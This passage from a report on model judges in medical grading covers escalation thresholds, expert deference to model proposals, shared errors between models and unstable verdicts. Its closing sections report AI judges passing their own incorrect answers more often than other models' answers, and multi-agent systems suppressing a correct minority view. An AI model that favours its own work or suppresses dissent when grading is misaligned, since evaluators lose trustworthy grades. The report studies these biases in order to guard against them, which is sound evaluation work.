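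The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, and the rule allows it to show a loss of at most two percentage points. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the procedure gets two wrong that GPT-6 got right and corrects none of GPT-6's errors. The average loss is two points, but the pessimistic estimate is 4.3, so the threshold fails. Li and colleagues estimate that, with about 100 labels, using the pessimistic estimate instead of the average cuts the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

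*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues, offers guarantees of agreement with people when one model judge passes items to another, as Li and colleagues describe it. A guarantee calculated from a labelled sample holds only if later items resemble that sample. For example, a threshold set on questions about adult medicine may not hold for questions about babies. An evaluator who tries several thresholds also has to allow for how many she tried, because one may look safe by luck.

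A threshold can fail on new data, as results from Li and colleagues show. They chose a threshold for escalating from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol by testing on 96 pairs, only 32 from JudgeBench and 64 from RewardBench. Using the plain average, they set it at 0.7. On new pairs, the combined procedure was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench.

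A guarantee of agreement with people also offers no protection against errors that the model shares with the physicians who labelled the sample.

### Proposals that experts accept or reject

Checking a written proposal is quicker than starting from nothing, but experts may defer to it. In the study by He and colleagues, experts who checked a model's rewritten codebook spent about a third as long as those who labelled disputed items, and accuracy barely changed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the experts had less time and worked on different labels. The model had no guidance on how the experts would settle borderline cases, so its drafts may have helped them little.

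Thakur and colleagues found that people matched GPT-4o on 72% of items when they could see its label, compared with 56% when they couldn't. If the two sets of items were equally hard, seeing the label removed just over a third of the disagreements. The sets covered different topics, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. People still rejected some of GPT-4o's worst mistakes when they could see its label. They chose "no support" where GPT-4o chose "full support" on 6.3% of items with the label visible and 5.9% without it.

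A model can save time and still lower accuracy. Suppose its proposals are right on 75% of splits, and a senior physician accepts 95% of the right ones but rejects only 60% of the wrong ones. On a pass/fail grade, rejecting a wrong proposal gives the right result, so she is right on 86% of splits (71% from accepting right proposals and 15% from rejecting wrong ones). If she would have been right on 90% working alone, the proposals have made her less accurate.

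The safeguards for adjudicators who read earlier graders' comments, such as recording a blind grade first and planting some wrong comments, would also work here. But if a physician grades the answer before reading the proposal, that takes up much of the time the proposal was meant to save.

### Errors that models share

Adding models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent votes. Thakur and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B grade the disputed items. On those that people had graded unaided, its kappa was 0.60 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and −0.20 with the people. An evaluator who used Llama to break these ties would mostly have ended up with GPT-4o's grades.

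Newer judges share errors too. JEV got 75 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs wrong and GPT-6 got 24 wrong, with 15 errors in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about five. Escalating from JEV to GPT-6 would leave those 15 errors uncorrected.

Using models from different providers still helps somewhat. He et al. found that models from different providers disagreed more than models from the same one, while asking a model to imitate particular experts produced little variety. But the evaluator should measure how much the models' errors overlap on items with trusted grades, rather than assume that models from different companies make different errors.

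### Unstable grades and false consensus

A model can change its vote even when the answer it is grading stays the same. JEV changed none of its verdicts across 96 repeated requests, but it changed four of 48 when Li and colleagues reworded the rubric. Swapping the order of the two responses changed JEV's verdict on 11.1% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-6. Confidence scores often revealed this instability in JEV, but not in every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported confidence of at least 0.9 in just over half of its reversals.

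If a model is given two physicians' reasons to break a tie between them, it should therefore be given those reasons in both orders. If its vote changes with the order, the answer should go to a person.

When several models discuss a grade, they may come to agree without much checking. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six systems in which language models played medical specialists and discussed a diagnosis. An automated audit of 14,400 cases found that models repeated their initial views in 98% of cases, gave undue weight to a role's authority in 29%, and suppressed a correct minority view in 5%.

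The auditor probably overcounted failures, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 it had flagged in a validation sample. These systems were also making diagnoses, and grading panels may behave differently. But the remedy takes little effort, because an evaluator can collect the models' votes separately and keep any dissenting reasons for an expert to read.

### Models that grade their own work

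A model may also favour its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models acting as judges passed their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. The gap was largest when judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and an expert-written reference reduced it. The researchers measured bias only towards a judge's own answers, so their results don't show how far a judge favours other models from the same company.

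The same conflict can arise when models settle disagreements about labels. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026), three models labelled opinions in reviews, and the best of them adjudicated among all three sets of labels. Negi and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the adjudicator towards its own labels.

The tiebreaker should therefore come from a provider whose models aren't under test. The same problem arises when the grades are reused. If GPT-6 settles 126 splits in a reference set, and a developer later uses the set to compare GPT-6 with other automatic graders, GPT-6's score will be inflated by agreement with its own decisions. The records should show which grades a model settled so that the developer can leave them out.
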